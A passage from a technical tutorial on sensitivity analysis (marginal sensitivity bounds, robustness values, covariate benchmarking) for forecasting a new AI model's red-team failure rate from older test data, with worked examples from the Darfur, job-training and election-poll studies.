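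The same problem can affect a single kind of case even when the overall rate looks reasonable. Suppose a third task family makes up 5% of the target, and the old testers tried it 100 times without a failure. Entering a failure rate of zero for that family adds nothing to the bound at any Γ. Using its one-sided upper limit of 2.95% instead adds 0.15 percentage points to the adjusted rate and 0.44 points to the bound at a Γ of 3. Adding up separate limits for many small families overstates the total, because the observed rates are unlikely to all fall that far below the true ones, but it is still safer than assuming a zero failure rate for a family with few tests.

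### Computing the bound when there are many covariates

The bound takes a few lines of arithmetic with two task families, but an analyst needs a general procedure when there are dozens of covariates or when the outcome is something like a severity score. The analyst first weights each old attempt using its observed covariates, then multiplies that weight by a number between 1/Γ and Γ to account for hidden factors. A computer finds the multipliers that maximize the weighted failure rate. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly even with many thousands of unknowns.

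Zhao and colleagues worked out a version for weighted averages, in which the weighted outcomes are divided by the total weight. They showed that the solution always gives outcomes above some cutoff a multiplier of Γ and the rest 1/Γ, so a computer only has to try each possible cutoff. With a yes/no outcome, every failure gets Γ and everything else gets 1/Γ.

In the example, the reweighted data contain 38 failures and 9,962 other attempts. At a Γ of 3, this pattern gives

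(38 × 3) ÷ (38 × 3 + 9,962 ÷ 3) = 3.3%,

which is almost three times the 1.14% found above. The failures have tripled, but the other attempts have also shrunk to a third, so the total weight has fallen from 10,000 to about 3,400. Dividing by this smaller total raises the failures' share 8.7 times, when the model allows a factor of three. The 3.3% is a valid upper limit, but a needlessly high one.

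Dorn and Guo identified this problem and proved that the range is almost always wider than it has to be. In their illustration, a coin flip decides who is treated, whatever the covariate. The procedure still allows for a one-in-three chance of treatment for people with a low covariate value and a two-in-three chance for people with a high value. Each of those chances is within the limit for a Γ of 2, but the data rule them out because half of each group was treated. The sharp range for the average outcome is −0.27 to 0.27, while the looser range grows without limit as the covariate becomes more variable.

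The bounds are sharp only if the multipliers average 1 within every kind of case, so that the hidden types' shares still add up to 100%. With continuous covariates, this requires infinitely many constraints, but Dorn and Guo showed that a single constraint, based on a quantile of the outcome, can replace them all. If an analyst estimates the quantile badly, the range will be too wide, at least in large samples. For yes/no outcomes, the formulas above already include the constraint, which is why they give 1.14%.

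### When balancing observed covariates helps

Nie and colleagues use a similar idea to narrow the range when carrying results from one place to another. They require the weights to stay balanced after the hidden multipliers are included. Without this requirement, the worst case can include a shift in age that the records rule out.

The benefit can be large when failures are common. Suppose one task family fails 90% of the time and another 10%, and each makes up half of the target. At a Γ of 2, constraining only the total weight gives a failure rate between 25% and 75%. The upper end requires the first family to be much more than half of the target, which contradicts the known mix. Holding each family at half narrows the range to between 42.5% and 57.5%. Dorn and Guo found the same pattern for continuous outcomes, where a hidden factor can change the estimate less when the recorded covariates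 predict the outcome better.

For rare failures, most of this benefit disappears. In the running example, the bound is 1.14% whether the analyst balances the task families or only fixes the total weight, because ordinary attempts are so numerous that a tiny reduction in their weight is enough to offset tripling the failures' weight. Recording another covariate would lower the bound at a given Γ only if it identified a group of attempts that fail more than 1/(Γ + 1) of the time, or a quarter of the time when Γ is 3. More detailed records can still correct the adjusted rate, and they leave fewer differences hidden, which may justify a smaller Γ.

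Nie and colleagues tested their method on a Californian welfare-to-work program that Los Angeles and Riverside had each evaluated in a randomized trial. They used each county's trial to predict the program's effect on earnings in the other county, then compared the prediction with the second county's own trial. Balancing made the ranges meaningfully shorter, and the ranges included the true answer once Γ was large enough. In a simulated data set with a true Γ of about 1.22, the confidence interval began to include the right answer at about that value, so the method was not overly cautious in that one simulation. Nie and colleagues left the choice of Γ in real applications to experts in the subject.

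### Confidence limits for the general procedure

Sampling error is harder to account for when the bound comes from a linear program, because each possible set of multipliers has its own standard error. Zhao and colleagues avoid calculating these by using the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new data sets at random from the original one. For each new data set, the analyst re-estimates the weights and finds the highest failure rate that Γ allows. After a thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these worst-case rates is the one-sided upper limit. Zhao and colleagues proved that, in large samples, these intervals cover the whole range of possible answers at least as often as intended. Finding each worst case takes little longer than calculating an ordinary average.

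In the running example, the sharp version of this procedure gives about the same result as multiplying 0.48% by Γ. The bootstrap doesn't help when the original data contain no failures, because every data set redrawn from them also contains none and gives a bound of zero. It also doesn't account for differences between models if the analyst redraws individual attempts. Redrawing whole models would be more appropriate, but four models are too few for that to work well.

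Sharper bounds can also produce intervals that miss part of the full range more often. In one of Dorn and Guo's simulations with 500 observations, intervals designed to cover the full range 90% of the time covered it about 85% of the time, while the looser intervals always covered it. Dorn and colleagues later derived standard errors for the sharp bounds, which make the bootstrap unnecessary. For yes/no outcomes, their limits remain valid in large samples under roughly the same conditions as an ordinary analysis that assumes no hidden factors.

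### When one extreme case determines Γ

A single Γ has to hold for every combination of case kind and hidden type, so the most extreme combination determines how large it must be. Critics therefore consider the model too pessimistic. Zhang and Zhao illustrate the objection with a simulation inspired by a job training program. Unrecorded motivation strongly affects whether people with plenty of free time join, but hardly affects whether people with little free time do. Γ has to be as high as 19 to cover everyone, although motivation changes the odds of joining far less for most people.

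Bertsimas and colleagues raise the related problem that strong hidden factors require a Γ so large that the bound is almost uninformative. In the example, a Γ of 50 would allow a failure rate of up to 19%. Their alternative assumes that outcomes with and without the treatment have similarly shaped distributions. But it needs outcomes from the treated group, which correspond to test results on the new model, so a developer who doesn't have those results yet can't use it.

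Zhang and Zhao propose limiting the average hidden change instead of the largest one. They compute the ratio between each case's weight with and without the hidden factor, and require the average squared ratio to be at most Σ. A Σ of 1 means no hidden change. A few extreme cases can have large ratios as long as most cases have ratios near 1. In their simulation, this gives a bound much closer to the truth than the worst-case model does.

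This works less well for rare failures. Zhang and Zhao deal with continuous outcomes, but applying the same kind of limit to the weights in the yes/no case gives a simple formula:

highest failure rate = p + √(p(1 − p)(Σ − 1)).

The ratios average 1, so Σ − 1 is their variance. The failure rate rises most when the ratio depends only on whether an attempt fails. In that case, with an adjusted rate of 0.38%, a Σ of 1.01 is enough to reach the 1% limit. Σ averages the squared ratio over all attempts, and failures are so rare that nearly tripling their rate hardly changes it.

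Suppose experts make 20% of the old attacks and 40% of the new ones, an ordinary but hidden change. Their attacks become twice as common and everyone else's become 0.75 times as common, so Γ is 2 and Σ is 1.25. The worst-case model gives an upper limit of 0.76% on the failure rate, while the average-case formula gives about 3.5%. An average-case limit may suit an outcome like income, but for rare failures it can be higher than the worst-case limit.

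A developer who thinks that extreme changes are confined to one kind of case has the simpler option of setting a different Γ for each kind. Dorn and Guo show that the worst case can be found separately for each value of the covariates, so Γ can vary with them. If family A could change by a factor of 4 but family B not at all, the upper limit is 0.80% + 0.18% = 0.98%. With a Γ of 4 for both families, it would be 1.52%. Relying on the lower limit requires good reasons to think that family B will stay the same.

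The model is also pessimistic in a way that neither change fixes. It limits how unevenly a hidden factor is distributed but not how strongly the factor affects failures, so the worst case is a factor that perfectly predicts which attempts will cause a failure. Real factors are weaker predictors than that. If experts succeed four times as often as other attackers, doubling their share from 20% to 40% raises the failure rate by a factor of 1.375, from 0.38% to 0.52%, rather than to the 0.76% that a Γ of 2 allows. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) accounts for a factor's strength as well as its distribution. It shows that the error in carrying a trial's result to a new population equals the strength of a hidden variable's influence on the treatment effect times the difference in that variable's distribution between the trial and the new population.

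## Robustness values: how strong a hidden factor must be to change the conclusion

The robustness value accounts for both how strongly a hidden factor affects failures and how unevenly it is spread between the old tests and the new use, and it measures each as a share of variation. The marginal sensitivity model accounts only for the uneven spread.

### Measuring strength with partial R²

R² is the share of the variation in one variable that other variables explain. Partial R² is the share of the remaining variation that one more variable would explain. Suppose testers score harmful replies for severity, and task family and language together explain 60% of the variation in the scores. If recording the attackers' skill would raise the total to 70%, skill explains 10 of the remaining 40 percentage points, so its partial R² is 25%. A variable that mostly repeats information already recorded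 has a low partial R², even if it closely tracks the outcome by itself.

Omitted-variable bias is the distortion caused by leaving a confounder out of a regression. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) describe it as the confounder's impact on the outcome times its imbalance between the treated and untreated groups. Their example is a study of whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur, Sudan, changed people's attitudes to peace. *sensemakr*, a guide to software for the method by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, uses the same study of 1,276 refugees. Injured refugees scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace than uninjured refugees with the same village, gender and other recorded traits.

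Bombs may have hit the center of a village more often, and people living there may have held different views anyway. Suppose the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the center. To account for the whole estimate of 0.10, people in the center would have to score about 0.4 higher than otherwise similar neighbors, because 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. A difference that large is hard to believe in small and fairly uniform villages.

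This calculation works for a factor with natural units, such as where someone lived. Political attitudes have no such units, and several hidden factors may act together. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrote the formula using partial R²:

|bias| = standard error × √df × √(R²ᵧ × R²ₜ ÷ (1 − R²ₜ)).

R²ₜ is the hidden factor's partial R² with the treatment, and R²ᵧ is its partial R² with the outcome. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observations minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. If several hidden factors act together, even in nonlinear ways, the formula gives an upper limit on their combined bias.

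For a given R²ₜ, the bias is limited even if the hidden factor explains everything left over in the outcome, because R²ᵧ cannot exceed 1. But the bias grows without limit as R²ₜ approaches 1, which matters a great deal for comparisons between AI models.

### The robustness value in the Darfur study

To reduce two numbers to one, Cinelli and Hazlett consider a factor that explains equal shares of the treatment and the outcome. The robustness value is the share at which the bias would cancel the whole estimate. Setting both shares in the formula equal and solving gives

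robustness value = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| ÷ √df.

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error. In the Darfur study, t is 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, so f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. A hidden factor could account for the whole estimate if it explains at least 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injuries and attitudes, but not if it explains less than that of both. If it explains more than 13.9% of one and less of the other, the analyst has to use the full bias formula.

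A weaker factor could still make the result statistically insignificant. To allow for this, the analyst divides the usual 5% threshold for t, about 1.96, by √(df − 1) and subtracts the result from f. That leaves 0.079, for which the same formula gives a robustness value of 7.6%. Cinelli and Hazlett also report an extreme case, in which hidden factors that explain all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2% of the remaining variation in injuries to reduce the estimate to zero.

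Collecting more data of the same kind leaves the 13.9% about the same, because a larger sample raises t and √df in proportion, so f barely changes. It only moves the stricter 7.6% closer to 13.9%. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate the difference between t and f with a t of 200, which means that a variable explains nearly all the remaining variation with 100 degrees of freedom, but less than 0.5% with 10 million.

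They also decline to set a threshold for an acceptable robustness value. In their view, a value of 15% offers little reassurance if nobody understands what determined who was treated, but it could be persuasive if the researchers know that the recorded covariates account for nearly all of what did. In the Darfur example, they judged the robustness value by comparing it with the explanatory power of gender.

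### What a regression can test in red-team data

This regression needs outcomes from both groups, so an analyst with red-team data can use it to test a claim about past models, such as "the newer release fails less, other things equal", but not to forecast the failure rate of a model that nobody has tested.

If two models have faced the same number of attacks and there are no covariates to adjust for, f depends only on their failure rates. It is half the difference between the two rates, divided by the square root of the average of p(1 − p), where p is each model's failure rate. Franco's failure rates are 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Assuming equal numbers of attacks, the claim that Fable 5 fails less often than Opus 4.8 has a robustness value of 7.3%, and the claim that Fable 5.1 fails more often than Fable 5 has a robustness value of 11.4%.

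The second claim has the higher robustness value but weaker support, because Franco switched to a newer attacker for Fable 5.1. If Franco had not recorded the switch, the attacker would be a hidden factor that perfectly predicts whether an attempt was on Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. R²ₜ would be 1, and the formula would put no limit on the bias.

Any difference between two whole rounds of testing, such as a new attacker, a new team or a new set of instructions, causes the same problem. Running more attacks in each round would not help, and adding models helps only if the hidden factor sometimes stays the same when the model changes. The robustness value is therefore most useful for factors that vary among attempts on the same model, such as attackers' skill when each model faced both experts and beginners.

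The stricter version, which requires statistical significance, must also account for attempts being grouped by model. Cinelli and colleagues show how to do this by resampling whole groups of observations and finding the robustness value numerically, but four models are too few for that to be reliable.

### From a comparison to a forecast

*Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) extends the robustness value to weighted estimates, which need outcomes only from the source. Huang studied treatment effects, but the derivation is simpler for a failure rate.

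Let Y be 1 if an attempt fails and 0 if it does not. Let w be the weight that the analyst gives an attempt based on its observed covariates, and w\* the ideal weight that the analyst would have given it with the hidden factor on record. Both average 1 across the source. The adjusted rate is the average of w × Y, and the true rate in the target is the average of w\* × Y. If ε is the error in the weight, w − w\*, the bias is

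average of (ε × Y) = ρ × (standard deviation of ε) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between the weight errors and failures, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. The equality holds because ε averages zero, which makes the average of the product a covariance.

The standard deviation of ε is unknown and hard to judge directly, so Huang replaces it with a share. Within each kind of case, the hidden types have to add up to 100%, so the ideal weights average out to w. The errors are therefore uncorrelated with w, and the variances add:

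var(w\*) = var(w) + var(ε).

Let R² be the share of the variance of the ideal weights that comes from the errors, or var(ε) ÷ var(w\*). Then var(ε) equals var(w) × R² ÷ (1 − R²), and

bias = ρ√(var(w) × R²/(1 − R²) × σ²).

The analyst can compute var(w) from the weights but must make assumptions about ρ and R². A negative ρ means failures received too little weight, so the adjusted rate is too low. As in the marginal sensitivity model, the hidden factor can be the outcome itself, so the formula also covers changes in the AI model.

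In Huang's version, σ² is the variance of the treatment's effect across individuals. Nobody can observe it, because no one is both treated and untreated, so Huang uses an upper limit. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (Hartman and Huang, 2022) applies the formula to the weighted average of an outcome, for which σ² can be computed from the data. For a yes/no outcome, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the raw failure rate in the source.

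Hartman and Huang's examples are two state polls from the 2020 US presidential election. Weighting by age, education, party and other traits brought both polls closer to the result but didn't remove all the error. In Michigan, it reduced the Democratic lead from 7.25 points to 4.57, and the Democrats won by 2.78. In North Carolina, it turned a Democratic lead of 0.65 points into a deficit of 0.37, and the Democrats lost by 1.35. One hidden factor they suggest is interest in politics, which affects who answers polls but is missing from the population data that pollsters use for weighting.

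For the robustness value, the analyst sets ρ² equal to R² and finds the share at which the bias is just large enough to matter:

robustness value = ½(√(a² + 4a) − a), where a = (bias that would matter)² ÷ (var(w) × σ²).

This is the earlier formula with *a* in place of *f*². But the shares now describe errors in the weights instead of a hidden factor's relation to a treatment, so the Darfur study's 13.9% is not on the same scale as a value from Huang's formula.

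In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2022) derive limits on omitted-variable bias that do not require a linear regression. These limits also cover weighted averages of outcomes and shifts in the mix of covariates. Their approach suits an analyst who uses machine learning to adjust for many covariates. An analyst with only two task families and two scales can compute Huang's formula on a calculator.

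### The job-training experiments

Huang tested the method on a US job-training program that researchers had evaluated with randomized experiments at 16 sites. Huang used only the results from Omaha, Nebraska, to predict the program's average effect on women's earnings at the other 15 sites. The effect in Omaha was about $1,110. Reweighting the 636 women there to resemble the women at the other sites raised the estimate to $1,360.

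The robustness value was 0.41, meaning that the weight errors would have to explain 41% of the variation in each of two quantities, the ideal weights and the program's effect across women, to reduce the estimate to zero. Huang compared this with what the recorded traits explained and judged the estimate quite robust. The actual effect at the other sites was $1,250, so the prediction was off by $110.

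Huang repeated the exercise with Corpus Christi, Texas, where weighting turned an estimated loss of $210 into a gain of $730. The robustness value was only 0.14, and the actual effect elsewhere was $1,370, which was $640 more than predicted. This prediction was less robust than the previous one and much further off, but two sites are too few to establish a pattern. The robustness value also measured how easily a hidden factor could reduce the estimate to zero, whereas the estimate here was too low.

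### The robustness value for the new model

In the running example, the developer wants to know what would raise the adjusted rate of 0.38% to the limit of 1%, so the bias that would matter is 0.62 percentage points. The weights for the four kinds of case have a variance of 0.708. The raw failure rate is 1.10%, so the outcome variance is 0.011 × 0.989, or 0.0109. Then

a = 0.0062² ÷ (0.708 × 0.0109) = 0.0050,

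and the robustness value is 6.8%, or about 7%. If the weight errors explained 7% of the variation in the ideal weights and 7% of the variation in failures, and failures were the attempts that received too little weight, the new model's failure rate would reach the limit.

This result does not account for sampling error. Huang suggests choosing values for ρ and R² and then using the bootstrap to measure that error. A quicker approximation starts from the one-sided upper limit of 0.48% instead of 0.38%. This leaves a gap of 0.52 points and lowers the robustness value to just under 6%.

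The 7% also describes only one of the combinations that would bring the failure rate to 1%:

| Share of variation in ideal weights (R²) | Share of variation in failures (ρ²) |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% |
| 1.4% | 35% |
| 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 40% | 0.7% |

The second row shows the worst case from the marginal sensitivity model at its breaking point, where every kind of attack succeeds 2.6 times as often as before. That is a large change for the developer, but it accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in the ideal weights because failures are rare.

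A real hidden factor may be much more strongly related to the ideal weights than to failures, or the reverse. Suppose again that experts succeed four times as often as other attackers and that their share of attacks rises from 20% to 40%. The weight errors then explain 38% of the variation in the ideal weights but only 0.04% of the variation in failures. The first share is far above the robustness value and the second is far below it, so we cannot tell from the robustness value alone whether the model stays within the limit. The full formula gives a bias of 0.14 percentage points and a failure rate of 0.52%, which matches the direct calculation.

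*Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) proposes limiting only R² and finding the largest bias that this allows, so an analyst has to defend one number instead of two. For rare failures, though, the developer would have to argue that hidden factors explain less than 0.5% of the variation in the ideal weights (first row of the table). Zhang and Zhao's average-case limit has the same problem.

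### Rare failures make every R² small

When model failures are rare, even a powerful cause explains little of their variation, so 7% does not necessarily mean the result is fragile, even though it is much lower than Omaha's 41%. In the old tests, attacks from family A succeeded ten times as often as attacks from family B, yet task family explains only 0.7% of the variation in failures. Most attacks from family A were still unsuccessful, so knowing the family is little help in predicting the result of any single attack.

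The robustness value therefore depends on how common failures are, even when the relative safety margin is the same. The table below shows the example with every failure rate and the developer's limit multiplied or divided by ten.

| Failure rate, family A | Failure rate, family B | Adjusted rate | Limit | Breaking point | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 3.8% | 10% | 2.6 | 21% |
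| 2% | 0.2% | 0.38% | 1% | 2.6 | 7% |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.038% | 0.1% | 2.6 | 2% |

In every row, the new model would have to fail 2.6 times as often as the adjusted rate to reach the limit. The robustness value falls from 21% to 2% only because failures become rarer. A developer who required a robustness value of at least 10% would accept the model in the first row and reject the one in the last, although both have the same relative margin.

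A robustness value for a rare failure therefore means little unless the analyst knows how much a factor of known importance explains in the same data. Comparing values across kinds of harm is also misleading if one kind is much rarer than another.

### When the source already matches the target

The second trap makes a forecast look safer than it is. Suppose a developer with a limit of 2% expects the new model to face exactly the same mix of attacks as in the old tests. Every weight is then 1, the adjusted rate equals the raw rate of 1.10%, and var(w) is zero. For any R² below 1, the formula then gives a bias of zero, even though a hidden factor could still matter.

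That is wrong. If the share of experts doubled from 20% to 40%, as before, the failure rate would rise to 1.51%, even though every recorded covariate matched perfectly. The formula breaks down because the weights based on observed covariates no longer vary. All the variation in the ideal weights then comes from the hidden factor, so R² is exactly 1 and the formula calls for dividing by zero. Huang provides a separate formula for this case:

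bias = ρ√(var(w\*) × σ²).

The analyst now has to supply var(w\*), which is not in the data. It is 0.25 for the change in experts. With that value, the weight errors would have to explain about 3% of the variation in failures to push the rate to 2%, and in this example they explain 0.6%.

Huang considers an R² of exactly 1 unlikely in practice if the analyst has balanced at least one covariate that matters. But a near match causes almost the same problem. If family A made up 45% of the new attacks instead of 50%, with the scales unchanged, the variance of the weights would be 0.01 and the adjusted rate 1.01%. Against a limit of 2%, the robustness value would be 60%, compared with 7% in the running example, yet the breaking point would be lower, at 2.0 instead of 2.6.

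This is especially likely when careful developers design tests to match the expected use, because doing so makes the weights more equal. Conversely, including model scale in the running example raises the variance of the weights from 0.64 to 0.708 and lowers the robustness value from 7.2% to 6.8%, although scale has no relation to failures in those data.

An analyst can avoid the problem by specifying the standard deviation of ε directly, one step earlier in the derivation, or by using Γ, which does not depend on how much the weights vary. Either way, the analyst has to base the size of the hidden change on information other than the weights.

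## Using observed covariates to judge how strong a hidden factor could be

A breaking point of 2.6 or a robustness value of 7% helps a developer only if someone can judge whether a hidden factor that strong is plausible. Since nobody can measure the hidden factor, an analyst can instead leave a recorded covariate out of the analysis and see how large an error that causes.

To judge how strong a hidden factor could be, the analyst drops one observed covariate, recomputes the weights or the regression, and compares the result with the full version. The difference shows how strong that covariate would have been as a hidden factor. The analyst then asks whether the actual hidden factor could be as strong, or k times as strong. The choice of k still has to be argued for, because the data supply only the benchmark.

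### Benchmarks for Γ

In the running example, the developer recorded task family and model scale. Without task family, the weights depend only on scale, so every attack on a large variant gets a weight of 70% ÷ 60%, or 1.17, and every attack on a small variant gets 30% ÷ 40%, or 0.75. Without scale, the weights are 0.2 for family A and 1.8 for family B. Dividing the full weight by each of these gives the factor that the dropped covariate was responsible for:

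| Kind of case | Full weight | Full weight ÷ weight without family | Full weight ÷ weight without scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, large variant | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| A, small variant | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| B, large variant | 2.10 | 1.80 | 1.17 |
| B, small variant | 1.35 | 1.80 | 0.75 |

Γ has to cover the factor furthest from 1 in either direction. For task family that is 0.20, so Γ is 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5. For scale it is 0.75, so Γ is 1.33. Multiplying the adjusted rate of 0.38% by each Γ gives an upper bound of 1.9% for a hidden factor as strong as task family and 0.51% for one as strong as scale. The first bound is almost twice the developer's limit, and the second is about half of it.

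The value of 5 comes from family A becoming five times rarer, which lowers the failure rate. This shows that a change of this size can happen between these tests and this use, but not whether a hidden shift would raise or lower the failure rate. If a dangerous but unrecorded type of attack made up 10% of the old tests and makes up 50% of the new use, it is five times as common as before. No kind of attack became more than 1.8 times as common when the developer accounted for task family, and a Γ of 1.8 would give a bound of only 0.68%, but it would not allow for a fivefold increase in a hidden type of attack.

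A developer could argue that it will go the same way. Testers look for weak spots, so they may have tried every dangerous kind of attack more often than real users will, including the kinds nobody labeled. That would justify using 1.8. The argument is weaker if the new model will attract determined attackers, who also look for weak spots.

Because Γ is a multiplier, the easiest way to define "k times as strong" is to raise Γ to the power k. Task family has a Γ of 5, so a factor twice as strong has a Γ of 25, because two independent hidden factors that each have a Γ of 5 can together make a type of case up to 25 times more common. On this scale, the breaking point of 2.6 corresponds to a factor 0.6 times as strong as task family or 3.4 times as strong as scale. Allowing for sampling error in the failure rate lowers the breaking point to 2.1 and these figures to about 0.5 and 2.5.

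The analyst has to use the same definition of Γ for the benchmark as for the bound. Rosenbaum's model compares two cases, so its benchmark is the ratio of the weights of families B and A, which is 1.8 ÷ 0.2, or 9. Entering this 9 in the formula for Tan's model would give an upper bound of 3.4% instead of 1.9%.

A tiny group of cases can also determine the benchmark. If one language made up 4% of the old attacks and will make up 0.2% of the new ones, leaving language out of the covariates gives a Γ of at least 20, even though that language hardly affects the overall failure rate. If none of the new attacks use that language, Γ is infinite. Merging very small groups before computing the benchmark avoids this, but the analyst should choose the groups before seeing the results.

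The opposite problem arises when the developer designed the old tests to match the new use. If family A had made up 10% of the old attacks, dropping task family would change nothing and its benchmark would be a Γ of 1, but only because the developer had matched the mix. Nobody could have matched factors that nobody recorded, so this benchmark would not indicate how strong those factors could be. A covariate is a useful benchmark only if its mix was free to differ between the old tests and the new use.

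### How far a similar factor would move the failure rate

The benchmarks for Γ ignore how strongly a covariate affects failures. Huang's method takes this into account by using two multiples. The first, k_σ, compares the variance of the weight errors that the hidden factor causes with the variance of those from dropping the covariate. The second, k_ρ, compares how strongly the two sets of errors correlate with the outcome, which in red-teaming is whether an attempt fails. Substituting both in Huang's bias formula and simplifying gives

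bias = k_ρ × √k_σ × (change in the adjusted rate when the covariate is dropped).

When both multiples are 1, the analyst only has to recalculate the adjusted rate without the covariate. Dropping task family raises the rate from 0.38% to 1.10%, a change of 0.72 percentage points. Dropping scale leaves it at 0.38%, because the large and small variants failed equally often.

Leaving out task family made the estimate too high. For a safety decision, the concern is a hidden factor that makes it too low by the same amount, so the analyst adds 0.72 points to the adjusted rate of 0.38% and again gets 1.10%, which is over the 1% limit. The adjusted rate is 0.62 points below the limit, and 0.62 ÷ 0.72 is 0.86, so a hidden factor that moves the rate 86% as far as task family does is enough to reach the limit. The benchmark for scale is zero, so no multiple of it would reach the limit.

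The failure rate would rise from 0.38% to 1.10%, a factor of 2.9, if one hidden type of attack succeeded ten times as often as the rest, as family A does compared with family B, and its share rose from 10% to 50% within each family. The bound of 1.9% from a Γ of 5 is higher because it covers the case where all the failures come from the type that becomes five times as common.

| Hidden factor similar to | Failure rate, Huang's benchmark | Upper bound, Γ benchmark |
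|---|---|---|
| Task family | 1.10% | 1.90% |
| Model scale | 0.38% | 0.51% |

The middle column suits a developer who is willing to assume that the hidden factor affects failures about as strongly as the observed one. The last column suits someone who knows only how much the mix might change. Huang also proposes an extreme scenario, in which the weight errors are as closely related to the outcome as the data allow. This scenario is much too pessimistic for rare failures, since it implies that a factor whose weight errors have the same variance as task family's could raise the failure rate to about 8.9%.

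Huang's own benchmarks come from the job-training experiments. Weighting the results from Omaha had given an estimated gain of $1,360, and Huang dropped each of the eight recorded traits in turn:

| Trait | Error from a hidden factor as strong | Multiple needed to cancel the $1,360 |
|---|---|---|
| Being Black | $630 | 2.2 |
| Age | $480 | 2.8 |
| Previous earnings | $310 | 4.4 |
| Hourly wage | $250 | 5.5 |
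| Being married | $170 | 7.9 |
| Being Hispanic | $100 | 14 |
| High-school diploma or equivalent | $70 | 18 |
| Years of education | $20 | 60 |

Huang concluded that a hidden factor would have to be substantially stronger than any of these traits to cancel the effect. The original study had also found large differences by race, age and previous earnings, which supports using them as benchmarks. The actual error was $110, less than the errors for the five strongest traits but more than those for the other three. A researcher who had used only years of education as a benchmark would have expected an error of about $20.

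For some of these benchmarks, too, one share is above the robustness value and the other is below it, so the analyst has to compute the bias. A factor like age would explain 6% of the variation in the ideal weights and about 56% of the variation in the program's effect, and the robustness value is 41%. In the running example, a factor like task family would explain 48% of the variation in the ideal weights and 0.7% of the variation in failures, and the robustness value is 7%.

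### The choice of covariate decides the result

The Darfur study gives opposite answers with different benchmarks. Cinelli and colleagues calculated how much of the estimated effect of being injured, 0.097, would remain if a hidden factor were some multiple as strong as gender or home village:

| Strength of the hidden factor | Remaining estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 × gender | 0.075 |
| 2 × gender | 0.053 |
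| 3 × gender | 0.030 |
| 0.1 × village | 0.020 |
| 0.2 × village | −0.068 |
| 0.3 × village | −0.17 |

A hidden factor three times as strong as gender would leave the estimate positive but no longer statistically significant. A factor only a fifth as strong as village would reverse it. Someone could therefore make the finding look solid by reporting only the first three rows, or discredit it by reporting only the last three.

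Cinelli and colleagues justify the comparison with gender by how the attacks happened. The government's bombs were too crude to aim at anything smaller than a village. Militias had little information about individuals, and the main way they singled people out was by targeting women. Within a village, then, gender was probably among the strongest influences on who was hurt, and a hidden trait several times stronger would be surprising. Village also mattered, because some villages were attacked much more heavily than others. But the regression already compares people from the same village, so a hidden factor would have to act within villages. The researchers therefore think a hidden factor is unlikely to be even a tenth as strong as village.

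They also expect critics to explain why a confounder could plausibly be more than twice as strongly related to injury as gender is, not just to say that some confounder may exist. A weaker one could not cancel the estimate even if it explained all the remaining variation in people's attitudes.

For a red-team forecast, the equivalent argument has to rest on how the old tests and the new use differ. In the running example, the new model passes if hidden factors resemble scale and fails if they resemble task family. A developer who hired the same attackers, gave them the same instructions and changed little in training might defend the comparison with scale. If different people will attack the new model, it is hard to see why attackers' skill or persistence would change less than the mix of task families does.

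Dropping one covariate at a time can also underestimate the importance of a factor that several covariates share. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) warn in *Calibrated sensitivity models* that this happens when some covariates are similar. If red-team records include both the language of an attack and the attacker's country, dropping either may change little because the other carries most of the same information. In Huang's table, years of education may look unimportant partly because the weights also included high-school graduation.

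The remedy is to drop similar covariates together. Cinelli and colleagues had to do this for village because it enters their regression as 485 separate yes/no variables. They also combined gender with whether people had voted before the conflict, and a hidden factor three times as strong as the pair would leave an estimate of 0.024. In the running example, dropping both task family and scale gives a Γ of 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7, and an upper bound of 2.5%.

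Analysts can also summarize several benchmarks by their maximum or their average. McClean and colleagues think either can be justified, and note that the average gives narrower bounds. For red-team data, the average seems hard to defend. The changes are 0.72 points for task family and 0 points for scale, so the average is 0.36 points, which would put the failure rate at 0.74% and let the model pass. Recording eight more covariates that have no effect would reduce the average to 0.07 points without making the new model any safer.

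It also matters whether the covariate describes individual attempts or whole models. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies*, Huang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) examined whether hospitals certified for excellent nursing have better results with emergency surgery patients. They had records of about 2.5 million patients but only 406 hospitals, and certification applies to whole hospitals. They show that leaving out a hospital-level covariate tends to cause more bias than leaving out a patient-level one. Their method splits the strength of hidden factors into a patient part and a hospital part, so researchers can judge each separately.

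A change in a model's training resembles a hospital-level factor, because it can affect every attempt on that model. Task family describes individual attempts, so it may be a poor guide to how much error such a change could cause. Scale is a closer comparison because it is a property of the model, but the developer has only two models of each scale.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

Cinelli and colleagues use simulated data to show that a method they call informal benchmarking fails. The method takes the share of variation that a covariate explains in the existing analysis and enters it in the bias formula as the share for the hidden factor. In their simulation, an observed covariate X and a hidden factor Z were independent and equally strong. Both influenced the treatment and the outcome, and the treatment had no effect on the outcome.

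A regression that adjusted only for X estimated the treatment effect at 0.5, when the true effect was zero. A researcher who correctly assumed that Z was exactly as strong as X, but entered X's raw shares in the bias formula, would have concluded that the true effect was 0.31.

The raw shares are too low for two reasons. First, the treatment consisted of equal parts X, Z and random noise, so X explained a third of its variation. The formula uses Z's share of the variation left after accounting for X, which is a half because only Z and the noise remain. Second, the outcome regression adjusts for the treatment, which carries information about Z. With Z missing from the regression, this adjustment halves the coefficient of X from 1.0 to 0.5. X therefore seems to explain about 10% of the remaining variation in the outcome, when the correct figure for Z is 33%.

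Formal benchmarking corrects both errors. The analyst states two multiples:

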